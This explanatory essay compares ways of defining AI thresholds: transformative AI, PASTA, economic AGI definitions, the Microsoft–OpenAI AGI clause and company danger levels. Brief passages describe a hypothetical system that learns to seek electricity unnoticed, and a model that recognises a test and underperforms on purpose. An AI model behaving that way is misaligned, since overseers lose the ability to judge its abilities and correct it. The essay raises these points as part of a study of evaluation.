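The objection was that we can't tell from the regular-person criterion what happens once a machine meets it. Fish's joke about regular people supports this, perhaps more than he intended, because people have always met the criterion, with very different results. The Romans met it and had no industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that if the invention of steam power had been enough, Rome would have had one. Americans have met it for the past 150 years, while their economy grew by about 2% a year.

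If a machine fully met the criterion, people could no longer keep an ordinary job just because machines couldn't do it. They might still keep it because the machine cost too much, the law required a person, customers preferred a person, or nobody trusted the machine. Any of these reasons could disappear even if the machine's abilities stayed the same.

A forecaster who knows only that a machine has met the criterion therefore can't predict how much work it will take over, or how quickly. If the machine costs $300 an hour and the law requires a person to approve every decision, it might do only a little clerical work for decades. If the same machine costs 20 cents an hour and there is no such law, it could take over most of a city's clerical work within a few years.

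## Can a criterion be defined by its consequences?

The natural answer to the objection is a consequence-based criterion, which defines the threshold by a system's effect on the world rather than by the tasks it can do. People who care about that effect can reserve a term for machines that change the world by a certain amount, and leave open which abilities that takes.

The best-known example is "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was about to make AI risk a priority. He wanted to know how many people AI might affect and how deeply, so he set aside whether machines would have anything like human consciousness. A transformative system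 could also lack many ordinary human abilities. It might only read scientific papers, think of hypotheses and design experiments to test them.

Karnofsky admitted that this left "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed definition. AI could meet it in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people ultimately credit with driving such a change.
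- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- It could drive such a change itself, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The condition about jobs is the closest to the regular-person criterion, but it adds a limit on cost and a date. Without the date, the list of jobs would change as machines took them over. If machines did all the bookkeeping, for example, hardly anyone would work as a bookkeeper. The remaining jobs would tend to be ones that machines couldn't do, so machines might never be able to do most of the jobs on the list.

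Measuring a machine by the share of jobs it can do can give a different result from measuring it by the share of wages those jobs pay. Suppose 60 workers earn $5,000 a year each and 40 earn $50,000. A machine that can do only the work of the 60 can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs pay only 13% of the wages. Karnofsky would count a machine that passed on either measure.

### What "transformative" leaves out

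Nobody can confirm that an AI system is transformative until the transformation is well under way. Suppose a new system raises economic growth from 2% a year to 4%, which would be an extraordinary change if it lasted. After three years, the economy would be only about 6% larger than it would have been otherwise, and economists could reasonably attribute the difference to cheap energy or the recovery from a recession. Karnofsky's condition about scientists could take even longer to check, because it depends on which technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" with the change.

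Because "transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, the term is a poor basis for safety rules. If a government required precautions only for transformative AI, the requirement would not apply to a system until it had already had the effects that the precautions were meant to prevent.

The verdict also depends on much besides the machine, such as its price, so an engineer who examined only the machine couldn't reach it.

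People disagree about the size of the change too. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it, and thought this might be partly because of all the talk of AI bringing a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar.

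In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. The claim that transformative AI will transform the world is no more informative. Someone who expects machines to do little besides clerical work for decades can accept it without changing their mind, because they will say that those machines aren't transformative.

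People can still use the term to make real predictions. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which someone who expected AI to have only modest effects would have rejected. He also thought that anything that met his detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, although neither strictly implies the other. He could be wrong about that, because a machine might do most of the jobs of 2016 for the same cost as human workers and still change much less than the industrial revolution did, for example if laws kept it out of most workplaces. So people can still disagree about AI's consequences, but they would now be disagreeing about whether AI that meets the detailed definition would also meet the rough one.

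### Automating science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky later described a kind of AI that he thought could be transformative, which he called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA is one AI system, or several sharing the work, that can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He focused on it partly to avoid the "baggage" of AGI, because he thought something narrower could be enough to make this century the most important in history.

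Karnofsky defines PASTA by an ability, but he chose that ability because of what he expected it to lead to. The supply of people limits the pace of innovation today, since computers can't do all the work that new ideas require and the population grows slowly. People could copy PASTA systems and run them at different speeds. Some of the systems' ideas would be cheaper ways to make more systems, which would have more ideas. He thinks this loop could cause explosive progress even if the systems were only as good as people at making more of themselves.

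PASTA is a more useful term than "transformative AI", because someone who doubts the prediction can say which step they doubt. But its definition leaves open how large the speed-up would be. AI that automated all research would count as PASTA whether it made research 5% faster or a hundred times as fast.

PASTA may also come too late to serve as a warning. When a reader of *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggested it as a replacement for that term, the author liked the idea but wondered whether the bar was a bit too high. By the formula for partly automated jobs, machines that did 95% of research work could make research up to 20 times as fast. They would still fall short of PASTA, but most people would want to have finished preparing by then.

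To test for PASTA in advance, examiners could hand a laboratory over to machines for a year and see whether it kept making discoveries. The results might be hard to judge, because people often recognise an important discovery only years later. Karnofsky suggests using later citations to train an AI to judge whether papers are original, but citations take years to arrive too. Partial figures, such as Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude leads, are quicker to collect but don't show that a machine could do the rest.

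We also can't tell from the definition what such systems would tend to do. Karnofsky imagines a system that gets a positive signal in training whenever it gains control of more electricity, since new technology and profits often bring that about. It might start seeking electricity directly, and its makers might not notice until it was quite powerful. Another system with the same scientific ability might have no such aim.

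### Definitions based on economic value

Companies and investors often define AGI by paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This criterion is based on tasks, and market value helps determine which tasks count. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note an objection from Morris and colleagues that this definition treats other kinds of work as less valuable.

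The charter sets no date and no limit on cost, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Small changes in wording can also make the definition considerably easier to meet. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a person or better, which leaves out physical work and lets a machine qualify by only matching people.

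Other economic definitions use money as the score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and his co-author Bhaskar. A machine passes if it can turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. An accountant could check the result, but a machine could pass by luck. A machine that staked all $100,000 on a single fair bet that paid out $1 million would have a one in ten chance of passing. If 20 machines each did this, the chance that at least one passed would be about 88%.

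Hendrycks and colleagues avoid economic measures. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score doesn't directly predict how much work machines will take over. Predicting the effect on jobs therefore requires further evidence, but under their definition a change in wages or prices can't make a machine count as AGI.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI for a contract. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as the charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

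The companies later added a requirement that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's wording, which refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits. Accountants can only estimate that ability, although they can check past earnings.

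The $100 billion figure was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. It was not based on what machines can do. If the investors had been entitled to half as much, OpenAI could have reached "AGI" with a system half as profitable. A company might also earn $100 billion from advertising without building anything like AGI, or build AGI and earn very little because its competitors had built it too.

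Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft was said to be worried about a premature announcement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an expert panel would check such claims, but did not say who would be on it or what evidence it would consider.

The new agreement also reduced how much depended on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The agreement giving Microsoft a share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI.

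Each company therefore had a strong interest in the timing. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales was 20%, so if those sales were $50 billion a year, a one-year delay in the verdict could have been worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. Both chief executives had played down the idea of AGI earlier that year. The Decoder quotes Altman calling it "not a super useful term" and Microsoft's Satya Nadella describing claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

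In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they agreed new terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep a licence through 2032 but lose its exclusive rights. The announcement didn't mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about progress to mean that the clause had ended. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) also reports that the companies scrapped the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that "we gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

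The companies had used fixed dates and a cap on payments to replace a threshold that nobody knew how to apply. They could do this because they were dividing up money and access, and didn't need to know what the machines could do. A government that wants to prevent a cyber attack can't rely on a date, because a dangerous model might arrive before then.

### Abilities tied to a harm

AI companies' safety policies contain narrower thresholds, each of which pairs a testable ability with a harm it could cause and a response from the company. For cyber attacks, OpenAI's highest danger level, "Critical", covers models that could break into many well-defended systems with little or no human help. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. It said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses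 advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one concerns help with new kinds, which could do far more damage. Because the thresholds are separate, Anthropic can tighten its precautions at the lower one without waiting for evidence about the higher one.

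A model could cross any of these thresholds without being able to do everyday tasks such as planning a birthday party. The abilities that matter are the ones that could lead to the harm, so nobody has to decide which human abilities count. This is close to Chalmers's advice to ask what we need a concept for.

The thresholds also partly avoid the problem of disposition. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the criminal supplies the intention, so the company mainly needs to know whether the model could help and whether its safeguards would hold. But if a model might attack someone on its own initiative, the company also has to find out what the model tends to do.

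Testers can't let anyone build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they have to use safe substitutes, such as giving two groups a harmless task that needs similar skills and letting only one group use the model. Suppose 8 people out of 40 succeed with the model and 2 out of 40 succeed without it. The model may have quadrupled the success rate, but if it made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time. Someone has to decide whether this is enough evidence to act on. A cautious company could require the precautions unless its tests rule out the ability.

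OpenAI and Anthropic make the final decision on whether their own models have crossed these thresholds, although outsiders also test some models. A company that would lose sales by restricting a model has a financial interest in the decision, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, and it can also rewrite the threshold.

Unlike a plain capability criterion, these thresholds also specify a response. JoshuaZ thought the important issue was what happens after a machine reaches a certain point. People can decide some of that in advance, by agreeing that a company won't give the public full access to a model that can break into hospitals. They still can't tell how many attacks will happen, but they know what the company has said it will do.

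### A legal definition based on range

The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". It defines these as models that show "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many other products. The definition doesn't compare machines with people, so nobody has to decide who counts as a regular person.

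The Act leaves open how wide a "wide range" is. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model will usually qualify if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act also has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

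Developers can estimate these amounts before training, which is a great advantage. But the amount of computing doesn't measure what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold, and another could stop training just short of it to avoid the duties.

The Commission can probably use a vague definition because its threshold is low. Leading chatbots are far above it and a chess program is far below, so most cases are easy to decide. Microsoft and OpenAI had only one case to decide, and it was likely to be hard.

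### Checking, predicting and gaming

| Type of threshold | Can people check it in advance? | Can they tell from it what follows? | How could someone game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based, such as the regular-person criterion | Largely, with a good sample of tasks | No, they need further premises | Train the machine on the test, or choose an easy list of tasks |
| Effect-based, such as transformative AI | No | Only because the effect is part of the definition | Claim credit for a change that had other causes, or dispute the cause to delay the verdict |
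| Ability tied to a harm, such as OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Partly, with safe substitutes for the real harm | They know what response to expect, but not how much harm will occur | Test the model weakly, or rewrite the threshold |

PASTA is a task-based criterion in this sense, although Karnofsky chose it for the effect he expected it to have. The $100 billion criterion was partly task-based and partly defined by its effect, because it concerned an ability to produce an effect.

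Effect-based thresholds are probably the hardest to game, because a developer can't fake effects on the scale of an industrial revolution. With the other two types, the developer's preferred result can influence the outcome. A company that hopes to announce AGI wants its machine to pass, so it may train the machine on tasks similar to those in the test. If a company would have to restrict a model found to be dangerous, it wants the model to fail, and the easiest way to get that result is to put little effort into the testing.

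Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system in 2% of attempts. If the company testing it lets it try ten times, there is an 82% chance that it will fail every time and appear harmless. A criminal who let it try 200 times would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Examiners therefore need to give a model at least as many attempts, and as many tools, as a determined attacker would. They also have to consider that a model may recognise the test and do worse on purpose.

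People can later check whether a threshold was in the right place by looking at its effects. If several models reached the Critical level over two years and losses from cyber attacks barely rose, the level might be too low. Alternatively, the precautions might have worked, so investigators would have to look at what happened when someone released a similar model without those precautions.
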